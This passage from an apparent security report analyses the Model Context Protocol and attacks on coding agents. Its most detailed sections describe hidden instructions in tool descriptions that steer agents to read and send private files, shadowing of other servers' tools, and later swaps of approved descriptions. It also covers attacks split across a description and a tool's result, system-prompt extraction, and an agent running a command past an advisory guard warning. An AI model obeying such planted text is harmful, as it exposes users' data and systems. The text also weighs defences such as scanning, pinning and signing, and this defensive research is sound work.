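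The benefit is also small compared with the other problems *Takedown* found. Of the 15 security issues it reported to vendors, two were disabled tools that the model could still call. The other 13 involved approval settings, shell command parsing, file access and similar matters, and changing the call format would have fixed none of them. A developer choosing between the two routes should probably still prefer the provider's, with strict mode on, because it removes some failures and has few drawbacks.

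### Which agents use which route

In the 2026 revision of the paper that introduced the term "tool invocation prompt", Xie and colleagues sort six coding agents by where their tool definitions appear. Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Trae list them in a separate array, while Cline and Windsurf include them in the system prompt. To simulate the first four agents, the researchers sent the tools through the provider's interface and read the calls from the structured field. To simulate the other two, they put everything in the system prompt and searched the model's ordinary text for calls.

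The classification is based on a public collection of leaked prompts, not on information from the vendors, and it is partly out of date for Cline. The researchers tested Cline 3.20.8 and 3.82.0, but Cline switched to the provider's interface for newer models in version 3.35. The classification is therefore better evidence about mid-2025 than about current releases. The collection also includes the tool arrays of all four agents that define tools in a separate field, which suggests that using such a field does not keep the definitions secret.

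Xie and colleagues ran attacker-chosen commands on all six agents. The agents differ in too many other ways for this result to isolate the effect of the call format, but it shows that the provider's interface was not enough to stop such an attack.

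## Model Context Protocol: tool descriptions written by third parties

Cline's developers could read the definitions of its built-in tools before each release. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets an agent use tools that its developers have never seen, with definitions written by whoever built the servers it connects to.

MCP appeals to client developers because they write the connection code once and get access to every tool built to the same standard. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls MCP the de facto standard for communication among AI services and says its spread outpaced the development of its security model.

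The client either starts a server as a program on the user's computer (a local server) or connects to it over the internet (a remote server). The specification calls the whole agent program the "host" and the connector inside it the "client", but people ordinarily use "client" for both.

### The exchange, message by message

The latest revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake between client and server, so every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A client may still begin by querying the server for the versions and features it supports.

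The client then asks for the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant page of the specification, gives a sample answer with yet another weather tool. Trimmed, lightly reworded and with an annotation added, the request and the answer look like this:

```
{"id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}

{"id": 1, "result": {
   "tools": [
     {"name": "get_weather",
      "title": "Weather Information Provider",
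      "description": "Current weather for one place.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["location"]},
      "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}}],
   "ttlMs": 300000}}
```

The name, description and schema also appear in function calling. The title is the name shown to the user, and in the annotation, the server's author claims that the tool changes nothing. The last field sets how long the client may treat the list as fresh, here five minutes.

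The protocol lets the client decide how to present a tool to the model. A client that uses function calling can copy the tool's name, description and schema into the provider's format almost unchanged, and no step requires anyone to read them.

The specification defines the description as "human-readable", but its advice on tool design is to use the field to inform the model. For example, the description of a tool that creates a shopping basket should mention when baskets expire so that the model can take this into account. Honest descriptions, like malicious ones, often contain instructions for the model, so the two are hard to tell apart by form.

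When the model writes a call, the client forwards it to the server and gets a result:

```
{"id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather",
            "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}}

{"id": 2, "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
                "text": "72 F, partly cloudy"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The server may instead reply that it needs more input, such as the user's GitHub name. The client then collects this input and repeats the call with it. If the tool fails, for instance because a flight date is in the past, the server describes the problem in the result, and the client should pass this description to the model so that it can correct the call. The server's developer therefore also writes the error messages that the model reads.

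A server's tool list can change after a client has fetched it. Since the July revision, the server sends change notices only to clients that subscribe to them, and other clients get the new list only when they next fetch it. The notice is one line and does not specify what changed, so a subscribed client has to request the whole list again and compare it with the old one.

### What the specification asks of clients

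The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for strong recommendations. These are the rules that bear most directly on who controls the prompt and the calls:

| Matter | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A person is able to deny them | Should |
| Tool inputs | The client shows them to the user before the call | Should |
| Annotations | The client treats them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Must |
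| Tool results | The server sanitises them | Must |
| Tool results | The client validates them before the model reads them | Should |
| Changed tool list | The server notifies clients that have subscribed | Should |
| Wording of a description | No rule | None |
| New approval after a change | No rule | None |

The MCP specification recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations" but does not require one, so a client that runs every tool call automatically can still comply. The strictest rule on tool results applies to the server, so it offers no protection if the server is the attacker.

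Security researchers have complained that MCP lets clients accept tool descriptions without checking them, and the current wording of the specification does allow this. The specification does require checks on other parts of a tool's definition. The schema must be valid, and a client that connects over HTTP must discard any tool that misuses an optional field for copying arguments into message headers. Such a client must reject a tool even for a stray space in a header name. Descriptions are treated differently because code can recognise an invalid header name but not a manipulative sentence, a limit that also applies to Cline's rules on malicious servers.

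In both the November 2025 revision and the July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol, the overview page advises readers to consider "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That wording could well include the description field, but it doesn't specify what a client should do with an untrusted description. A client can ignore an annotation and lose little, but if it withholds the description, the model has only the tool's name and schema to go on.

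The same page says that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. This wording is stronger than the recommendation in the table, but the "must" is in lower case, and the page gives such words their binding sense only in capitals. The page also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. Even a strict consent rule would cover only the call, which comes after the model has read the description.

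### Annotations, and why the author's word is not enough

Annotations are the part of a tool definition written for the client's code. They include four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume the riskier answer to each.

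A client can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for approval. It might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before a destructive one. The tool's author sets these hints, whereas in Cline the model set the flag that decided whether a command needed approval. A malicious author can therefore label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

The protocol's maintainers knew when they designed tool annotations that clients might not be able to trust them. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They advise developers to rely on deterministic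 controls, such as a sandbox or a network block, for any real guarantee.

This leaves the client to decide which servers to trust. In March 2026 the maintainers reported that most clients trust every server the user installs. If so, the requirement to distrust annotations has little effect in practice, because the user vouches for a server just by installing it, perhaps after reading only its name.

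The maintainers also note that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. A tool that searches email is harmless alone but riskier alongside one that reads web pages and one that sends messages. The writer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. MCP makes this combination easy to assemble because users routinely connect several servers, and no server's author can declare what the others do. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

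### The disclosures of April 2025

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described what the company called a tool poisoning attack, in which a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, which developed security products for agents, tested the attack on Cursor, a coding agent, with a tool presented as adding two numbers. The description contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and send their contents as an extra argument, and Cursor's agent followed them.

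Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key. The user was able to deny the call, as the specification recommends, but the dialog gave them no reason to. The problem is in the display, so a client developer could fix it without changing the protocol.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so the visible log contained only calls to the trusted email tool, and the attacker's address appeared only in the arguments.

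Shadowing follows from how the prompt is built. The client may run each server as a separate, unconnected program, but it collects all their tool definitions in one list, which the model reads as a whole. The specification has no field for limiting a server's text to its own tools, and it is hard to see how such a field would bind a model.

The third problem was that a server can change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to package indexes such as Python's, where an author can publish a harmless program and add malicious code in a later version. NSA summarises a demonstration in which researchers combined the last two methods, using the messaging service WhatsApp. A malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description led the client to expose messages through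 a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

Three weeks after Invariant Labs, the security company Trail of Bits published *Jumping the line*, which focused on the period before any tool is called, when the tool descriptions are already in the prompt. The company used a description that led models to add a harmful prefix to ordinary terminal commands. The clients and models it tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed the description's instruction while using other tools.

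A user could notice the prefix when the client asks them to approve the terminal command, but Trail of Bits doubts that this helps much. Many clients let users approve commands automatically, and people tend to consult an assistant at the edge of their expertise, where they are least able to spot a harmful addition.

Both companies showed that the attacks were possible, but only later benchmarks measured how often they succeed. Invariant Labs recommended its own product among the remedies, which is a reason to discount its warnings a little. But the mechanism is simple enough that readers hardly need to trust either company to accept the demonstrations.

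### What the maintainers count as a vulnerability

Invariant Labs described tool poisoning as a critical vulnerability in MCP itself. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which contains the project's rules for vulnerability reports, is based on a different view of trust, at least for local servers. The policy notes that client and server may run with the same privileges on the user's machine, and that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The project's software therefore does not try to protect the client from a local server over the connection between them.

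This argument is strong for local servers. A program running under the user's account can usually open the user's private files directly, without going through a model, so malicious software is a bigger problem than its tool descriptions.

The argument fails for remote servers, because a program on somebody else's machine has no access to the user's files. If its description can get the agent to read a file and pass on the contents, the attacker gains access that the server didn't have. The same is true of a local server that runs in a sandbox, and of shadowing, where the attacker gains the use of an account that only another server can reach. The policy limits its statement to local connections, and problems that can be reached through remote connections remain in scope.

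Two servers may offer tools with the same name, and the specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for example with a prefix. Cursor added prefixes, but Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found that it ignored them when it ran the tool. Cursor called whichever of two email tools came first in the list, regardless of which one the model chose. In response to a report, Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. That is understandable for an accidental clash of names, but an attacker whose server comes first could use the same fault to intercept a call meant for another server.

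Li and Gao examined three other clients: Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. None of the four checked whether a tool the model called was still on the current list. When a conversation mentioned a tool from a server the user had since removed, the model sometimes called that tool, and the client tried to run it.

### Where servers come from

A poisoned description does no harm until somebody installs the server. Most users find servers through registries, which list them by name and purpose. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in late June and early July 2025. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, host the server files. The other four, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, link to files elsewhere, and 99 percent of their 52,539 listings pointed to GitHub.

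Li and Gao found 1,379 registry listings for servers that their owners had deleted. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. In 212 of these cases the account name was available, so a stranger could have registered it, put a new server at the old address and taken over the listing.

Attackers can also exploit renamed developer accounts. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but the redirect ends if somebody else claims the old account name and creates a project there with the same title. Li and Gao counted 304 accounts in this position. In 139 cases, the developer had already resubmitted the server under the new name, so the registry listed it twice, and an attacker could have taken over the older entry.

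Together, these come to roughly one takeover opportunity for every hundred listings on the four indexes. The survey did not claim any of the free names or look for past takeovers, so the figures count only possible takeovers. The measurements are more than a year old, and GitHub or the registries may have changed their rules since.

An attacker doesn't always need an abandoned account. On mcp.so, some developers had pasted their own GitHub access tokens into the public setup example for their server. Li and Gao found nine such tokens in 5,659 examples, and five were still valid. A valid token could let an attacker edit the real server's tool descriptions. mcp.so did not answer their report, but when they repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired. On npm, they found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In about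 four fifths of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Most of these developers probably meant no harm, but users can't tell from such a name who wrote a server.

Li and Gao also looked for poisoned descriptions in the code of servers listed on the four indexes. They found 18 servers with suspicious text, most of them demonstrations published by researchers. This low count is less reassuring than it looks, because their program searched for variations on phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that draw the model's attention, and a careful attacker would avoid both. The program also missed tools that a server assembles while running, and it would have passed a server that changed its description later. The count still suggests that crude attacks were rare on public indexes in mid-2025.

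### Scanning descriptions before the model reads them

Trail of Bits recommends that users read all descriptions before connecting a server and use automated scanners to filter suspicious ones. Of the usual remedies, only scanning can catch a description that was malicious from the start.

Malicious tool descriptions are hard to detect because honest authors also write instructions to the model. For example, Li and Gao's program flagged the description of an email tool that told the model to call a second tool afterwards to mark the message as handled. The author seems to have meant well, but the sentence has the same form as an attack. A strict scanner will block such tools, while a lenient one will miss malicious instructions that sound helpful.

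A scan also applies only to the text the scanner received. The specification forbids servers from varying the tool list between connections but lets the list depend on the caller's permissions, so a scanner without the user's credentials may legitimately get a different list. A malicious server could simply ignore the rule. The client can avoid this problem by scanning the definitions it is about to send to the model.

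MCP scanners are easy to find, and the NSA names four. It recommends them for finding unauthorised or badly configured servers on an organisation's network, which is a different task from judging the wording of a tool description. It considers security proxies that understand MCP still limited and immature.

### Pinning and renewed approval

Pinning deals with descriptions that change. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that will in practice differ if any character differs. It stores this value and compares it each time it fetches the list. With *H* for the hash function:

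```
at approval:       h0 = H(definition)
at each listing:   h  = H(definition)

h = h0             -> offer the tool to the model
h differs from h0  -> withhold it and ask the user
```

The hash must cover everything the model will read, including argument descriptions, or an attacker can put new text in the part left out. The client must also treat an added tool as a change, because a new tool can shadow an old one without altering it. Hashing each tool separately prevents false alarms when a server returns the same tools in a different order, which the specification discourages but does not forbid.

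Invariant Labs proposed pinning in its April notice, and Trail of Bits recommended an alert whenever a tool appears or its description changes. Pinning would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, and it can't detect a server that changes its code but keeps its description. For local servers, users can also pin the version of the whole program, but Li and Gao note that a common way of launching such servers downloads the newest version every time. For remote servers, the client can compare only the tool definitions.

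The hash does not cover tool returns, because they are supposed to vary. Li and Gao found that false instructions succeeded more often in error messages than in descriptions, so an attacker faced with a pinned definition can use error messages instead.

A pin only detects a change, and somebody then has to decide whether to accept it. It is safer for the client to compare descriptions itself than to rely on the server to announce changes, because a malicious server has no reason to announce them. The user's decision is less reliable than the detection. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) reports a study in which 15 of 20 participants, asked to choose servers for a task, picked at least one malicious server. Even after a warning that malicious servers were present, only one participant found all four, and eight found none. Participants found it especially hard to recognise descriptions that had changed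 after approval. Twenty people are too few for a firm estimate, but the result fits the experience with approval prompts in coding agents.

A client can make the decision easier by showing the old and new text side by side, so the user reads one altered sentence instead of a whole page. It would still have to ask the user about every legitimate improvement, and if a server rewrote its descriptions each week, its users would soon click "accept" out of habit.

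Pinning is available, mostly as an add-on to the client. According to MCP Playground's *MCP Security in 2026*, the scanner mcp-scan hashes descriptions on its first run and raises an alert if they later change. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies software that sits between client and server, compares tool schemas with a stored baseline and grades changes by severity. An organisation can require all its employees to use such a gateway, but an individual user has to know about the problem before installing a scanner. The NSA wrote in May 2026 that an approved server could often change its capabilities without new approval, and that users often did not know.

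### Signing definitions

Signing lets a client check who wrote a tool definition. The author computes a signature from the text with a private key, and the client verifies it with the matching public key. Verification fails if anyone has altered the text or signed it with another key.

Signing would help against the takeovers that Li and Gao describe. A stranger who registers an abandoned account gets the address but not the former owner's key, so a client that knows the original key would reject the new server's definitions. Pinning protects only people who installed the server before the takeover, while signing could also protect those who install it later, provided the registry publishes the right key. A leaked GitHub token would also be less useful to an attacker, as long as the author keeps the signing key elsewhere.

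A signature does not protect against an author who is malicious from the start or becomes malicious later, because that author can also sign poisoned text. Signing also requires an authority that links keys to names. Without one, an attacker can publish a server under a similar name with a valid signature.

MCP relies on an encrypted connection, which protects messages in transit but does not show whether the server still belongs to the same person. The NSA observes that the protocol does not check message integrity, and suggests adding signatures and expiry times to messages so that nobody can replay an old one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity and verification controls as a separate threat class.

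The core protocol does not yet require signatures or renewed approval, but Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group has both on its agenda. The group's scope includes signed statements of a server's identity and whom clients should trust to vouch for them. It also includes tools that change after approval. The group has not yet decided whether to treat such a change as an ordinary new version, a reason to ask the user again, or a security event.

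## Attacks on real coding agents, tested in 2025 and again in 2026

Pinning and signing let a client check whether a tool definition has changed and who wrote it. They don't show how often a hostile definition works once a model has read it. Xie and colleagues measured this on commercial agents, first in September 2025 and again in a June 2026 revision that added newer agent releases and newer models.

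In every test, the attacker's MCP server was already connected. The results therefore cover only the second factor of this product:

```
P(harm) = P(server connected) × P(attack succeeds | server connected)
```

A rate of 1.0 means that the attack worked every time on users who had already installed a malicious server. Li and Gao's survey of registries is better evidence of how many people would install one.

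### Seven clients and six models

The first round covered seven clients. Cline, Cursor, Trae, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot work inside a code editor, Claude Code runs in a terminal, and Cherry Studio is a chat program with no built-in tool for running commands. The models were Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Only three clients offered all six, which left 31 client-model pairs. For each attack on each pair, the researchers made ten attempts by hand and recorded the share that had the intended effect.

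The user's requests were harmless. In the denial-of-service tests, the user asked for a route between two points on a grid, and a legitimate navigation tool was available. In the code-execution tests, the user asked the agent to write a maze game.

Denial of service worked on six of the seven clients. In Cline, it succeeded in all ten attempts with each of the four models from xAI, Google and OpenAI, and in none with either Claude model. The results in Cherry Studio and Cursor were nearly the same. But the attack stalled Claude Sonnet 4 every time in Copilot and four times out of ten in Claude Code. Xie and colleagues guess that the model's stricter structured output made parsing failures in Copilot more likely.

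Trae never stalled in 50 attempts with five models. The researchers credit the safety rules in its system prompt with keeping the model to the correct call format. The provider's calling interface can't fully explain the result, because Cursor and Copilot also send their tools in a separate array, according to the researchers' later classification, and both stalled with some models.

For code execution, Xie and colleagues tried two attacks. One relied on the tool description alone. The other used the description to get the attacker's tool called, and the tool's return to ask for the command. This table gives the success rate of the description alone, then that of the two together:

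| Agent | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Cursor | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| Trae | – | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Windsurf | – | – | – | 0.0 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
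| Copilot | – | – | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Claude Code | – | – | – | 0.0 / 0.9 | – | – |

Across all 25 pairs, the description alone succeeded in 29 of 250 attempts and the combination in 167. The combination did better in 22 pairs, equally well in two, and worse in one, Cline with Grok 4. It can do worse because the two attacks use different descriptions, so the combination isn't simply the first attack with something added.

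Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition, which keeps the attacker's instructions from getting lost in a long conversation. Timing may also matter, because a tool return arrives just before the model's next step and looks like the result of the model's own action. A client that scans or pins only tool definitions would miss the request for the command.

The gap is clearest in Claude Code, where the attack never succeeded with the description alone but succeeded in nine out of ten attempts with the combination. Claude Code's small guard model flagged the command as suspicious, but the warning was only advisory, and the main model went ahead anyway.

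In 2025, the combined attack succeeded more often with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all four clients that offered both. The researchers thought this was because the attack takes several steps and the newer model was better at completing them. They described Claude, Grok and Gemini as less well aligned and singled out GPT-5 as stronger.

### How much the client mattered

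The combined attack never worked on GPT-5 in Cline but worked nine times out of ten in Cursor. Some of that difference could come from the attack itself, because the researchers wrote separate text for some clients. The version for Cline had a description nearly twice as long as the one for Cursor.

Cursor, Trae and Copilot can be compared more cleanly because their attack texts have exactly the same number of tokens and so were probably identical. With GPT-5, the rates in these three clients were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, which differ too much to be due to chance. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, Cursor had the lowest rate of the three (0.2, against 0.5 for Trae and 0.8 for Copilot). The client clearly affected the rate, but none of the three was the safest with every model.

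With ten attempts per pair, an attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail every time in about 6 percent of tests (0.75 to the tenth power). A rate of 0.0 in the table therefore doesn't show that a pair was safe. Even a small success rate is enough for an attacker who can target thousands of users.

The paper's summary table of ticks and crosses overstates these results. A tick is supposed to mean that the researchers observed an effect consistently, but Cursor and Trae both have one for code execution through the description alone, which worked in each client with only one model, in two of ten attempts. Copilot's tick is based on three successes, also with one model. The ticks therefore don't reliably show which attacks each client resisted. The conclusion that every client failed in at least one way still holds, because each of the seven has at least one attack with a high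 success rate.

The attacks also needed a lot of text. For the combined attack, the descriptions ran from about 1,100 to 3,900 tokens, and the returns added another 300 to 740. An honest description may need only a few sentences, so a client could easily flag very long ones. This would not stop a determined attacker, though, because the shortest version of the attack, for Windsurf, still worked in 21 of 30 attempts.

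### Two defences from the first round

Xie and colleagues then tested whether a guard model could catch the attack text before the main model read it. They used the smallest version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has 22 million parameters and needs little compute. It caught four of the seven code-execution prompts and none of the seven denial-of-service prompts.

The second figure is hard to interpret. The guard missed three prompts, including the one for Cherry Studio, where no command could have run. It caught four, but three of those, for Cursor, Trae and Copilot, seem to contain the same attack text, so it may have detected only two different texts. A larger version of the guard, with 86 million parameters, might do better.

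The complete failure on denial of service is less surprising, because this kind of guard is designed to detect attempts to take over the model, and text that describes an unusual call format may contain no sign of one.

The other defence was an instruction at the top of the system prompt telling the model to check for malicious instructions from tools and to refuse if it found any. The researchers tested it through the model providers' interfaces, using the prompts they had extracted from the agents. A pair passed only if the model blocked the attack in all ten attempts. No pair passed for denial of service, and 8 of 25 passed for the combined code-execution attack.

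That is a demanding standard. If the instruction makes a model block each attempt with probability *q*, the chance of passing is:

```
P(pass) = q^10

q = 0.90  ->  0.35
q = 0.99  ->  0.90
```

An instruction that stopped nine attacks out of ten would thus fail the test about two times in three, so the 17 failures show only that the instruction was unreliable, not that it was useless. One of the eight passes, Cline with GPT-5, isn't evidence that the instruction helped, because the attack had not worked there even without it.

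The researchers recommend combining several defences and updating guard models as new attacks appear. This is sensible, but they tested each defence separately, so they did not measure how well a combination would work. Adding a second filter would help little if it missed the same texts as the first.

### The second round

The revision drops Cherry Studio and focuses on the six coding agents. The attack now has two phases. The researchers first try to obtain the agent's hidden system prompt, then use what they learn from it to write the text of the combined attack. They also ran attacks from MCPTox, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, three benchmarks covered in the next section, and found that the combined attack succeeded most often.

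An attempt now counts as a success if the agent calls its command tool as the attacker intended. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this measures control over the agent rather than damage, which also depends on the operating system and the network. They list approval settings among the choices that could have affected the results.

The useful part of the second round is that it varies the client and the model separately. In the 2025 results, a comparison of two clients with the same model also compared two companies' products. The revision includes an older and a newer release of the same product, and older and newer models in the same release. These are the results that bear most directly on the question:

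| What stayed the same | What changed | Success rates before | Success rates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models in Claude Code | Newer release of Claude Code | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| Two models in Cursor | Newer release of Cursor | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| One release of Cline | Newer Claude models | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.0 |

In the same release of Cline, the attack still succeeded every time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

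In the first two rows, the models were the same as before, so something in the newer client releases must have stopped the attack. The last row shows an effect of the model, because the client was the same.

Chance is an unlikely explanation even for the smallest of these changes, from 0.6 to 0.0. The rates come in tenths, which fits ten attempts each, as in the first round. If the release of Claude Code made no difference, the six successes could have fallen anywhere among the twenty attempts, and the probability that all six fell among the older release's ten would be:

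```
C(10,6) / C(20,6) = 210 / 38,760 = 0.005
```

Here *C(n,k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

The revision's abstract nevertheless claims code execution on every agent-model pair tested. The zeros for the newer Claude Code and for Cline with newer Claude models contradict this. The claim may describe only the older releases, but someone who reads only the abstract will think the agents are much more vulnerable than the results show.

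The low success rates may also understate the risk. The researchers adapted their text to each agent's leaked prompt, but they did not develop new attacks against the releases and models that resisted. A real attacker could study the defence and try something else. The new releases stopped this attack, which their developers could have known about for months, but a different one might succeed more often.

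### Progressive disclosure

Xie and colleagues attribute the newer clients' results mostly to progressive disclosure, in which a client first shows the model only the names of the tools and loads a full definition when the model needs it. The main purpose of this design is to save tokens, because the definitions from a few MCP servers with many tools can add thousands of tokens to every request.

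In the notation used for the prompt earlier, *D* normally contains the full definition *d* of each of the *n* tools from the first step. With progressive disclosure, it contains only the names, and a definition joins the contextual part *C* when the client loads it:

```
usual design:             D = d1 + d2 + ... + dn

progressive disclosure:   D = name1 + name2 + ... + namen
when tool k is needed:    C(t+1) = C(t) + dk
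```

Suppose a user has connected a malicious server and asks for a maze game. In the usual design, the model reads the attacker's tool description before it starts writing the game. With progressive disclosure, the model sees only a tool name unrelated to mazes and probably never requests the full description. The description then stays out of the prompt and can't direct the model to call the attacker's tool, so the tool never returns its malicious output. The same design should also hinder shadowing, in which a tool affects the agent without being called.

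The protection lasts only until the model loads the definition. If the malicious server offers something the user wants, such as access to a popular database, the model has good reason to load its definition, which puts the attacker in much the same position as before. An attacker could also choose a tool name that sounds relevant to almost any task. The maze game is therefore close to the best case for progressive disclosure. A fair test would also include requests that need the attacker's tool.

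The researchers call progressive disclosure the "decisive" layer of defence, but the Cline results don't support that as a general claim. When newer Claude models replaced older ones in the same release of Cline, attack success fell from nearly every attempt to none. Cline presented tools the same way to both, so the outcome in this client depended on the model. That way of presenting tools didn't protect Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.20 either.

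The attack has to get past both layers. For it to succeed, the attacker's text must reach the prompt, and the model must then act on it:

```
P(success) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model complies | text reaches it)
```

Progressive disclosure lowers the first factor and better training lowers the second, and the attack fails if either is close to zero. It failed against Claude Code's newer release running older models, and against Cline running the newer Claude models. Neither defense alone stopped the attack in every test.

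A narrower version of the claim holds up better. The developer of a client such as Cline lets users choose among models from several companies and can't retrain any of them. If some of those models comply with an attack every time, the developer can stop it only in the client.

Even for Claude Code and Cursor, the evidence for progressive disclosure is indirect. Developers change many things between releases, including the system prompt, the approval rules and any hidden guard models, so the comparison shows that some change in the client worked but not which one. To find out, a researcher would have to switch off progressive disclosure in a single release and repeat the attempts. Cursor's remaining rates of 0.1 and 0.2 also show that its changes did not block the attack completely.

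### Other tests of clients

Two other groups have found large differences between clients. In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on tests by the ASSET Research Group, which tried to make the agent hand over private files. The group also split its attack between a tool's description and a later result. Each part looked routine, but together they amounted to a request for the files. The tests used fake credentials in isolated projects, and the attacker's server was again already connected.

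Splitting the request in two raised average compliance from 42 percent to 82 percent across eleven models that the group tested through their providers' interfaces. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that two channels work better than one. Three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, went from never complying to always complying.

The group's results for GPT-5.4 are the most striking evidence that the client affects whether a model complies. GPT-5.4 complied in 90 percent of attempts in Cursor and in every attempt in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own terminal agent, but in none in Claude Code. Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied when the group called it directly, but it complied every time in Cursor, where the group split the request into three pieces. Because both the client and the attack changed, the Haiku comparison can't separate their effects.

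These are the group's own numbers. It recorded 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in one test the model withheld the obvious secrets and still sent source code containing a working key. The Hacker News warns against reading such a zero as "unaffected". Xie and colleagues' zeros call for the same caution, because a test that looks for one particular command would miss other actions the agent shouldn't have taken.

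Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven MCP clients, including Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and the chat program Claude Desktop. They reviewed published vulnerabilities and ran their own tool-poisoning tests. They found that Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible to tool descriptions that interfere with other tools and to data hidden in a tool call's parameters.

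They rated the risk, based on published reports, as low to medium for Claude Desktop and Claude Code, medium to high for Cursor, and high for Cline. Their criteria explain much of this order. A client gets a low rating if it keeps the user's instructions separate from tool text, asks a person before it runs anything, and limits how many calls the agent can chain without asking. A history of severe vulnerabilities raises the risk rating.

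Cline's rating seems inconsistent with the 2025 success rates. Averaged over the same six models, the combined attack worked in 48 percent of attempts on Cline and 83 percent on Cursor. But Xie and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, while Huang and colleagues also counted theft of API keys, poisoned project files and other attacks.

As with many of these findings, it is unclear what explains Claude Desktop's good result. It runs Anthropic's models, and Huang and colleagues list the models' training among its defences, along with permission prompts and classifiers that scan incoming text. Comparing finished products can show which one is safer, but not which of these defences a developer should copy.

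### Refusals that don't reach the tool call

In the first phase of their 2026 tests, Xie and colleagues used the leak described earlier, in which a tool argument asks for the hidden system prompt. It worked on 19 of 25 agent-model pairs, including every pair with a Claude or Grok model. Resistance to leaks and resistance to harmful commands don't seem to go together, since the newer Claude models did well against code execution in Cline.

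A leaked prompt is weak evidence for Xie and colleagues' general explanation that refusals learned in conversation carry over poorly to tool arguments, because models may treat a prompt as less sensitive than instructions for making a weapon. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly on five open-weight models.

The study used 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat message, one with tools available, and one with tools and added pressure of the kind found in attempts to break a model's safety training. The tools could, for example, transfer money, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. Twenty fixed rules in code determined whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected data or left out a required authorisation.

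A simple count of unsafe calls would mix two problems, since some models also refuse too little in chat. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat:

```
divergence = (refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools) / (refused in chat)
```

The table gives the divergence without added pressure. Its last two columns compare a neutral system prompt with one that contained explicit safety reminders.

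| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | With neutral prompt | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

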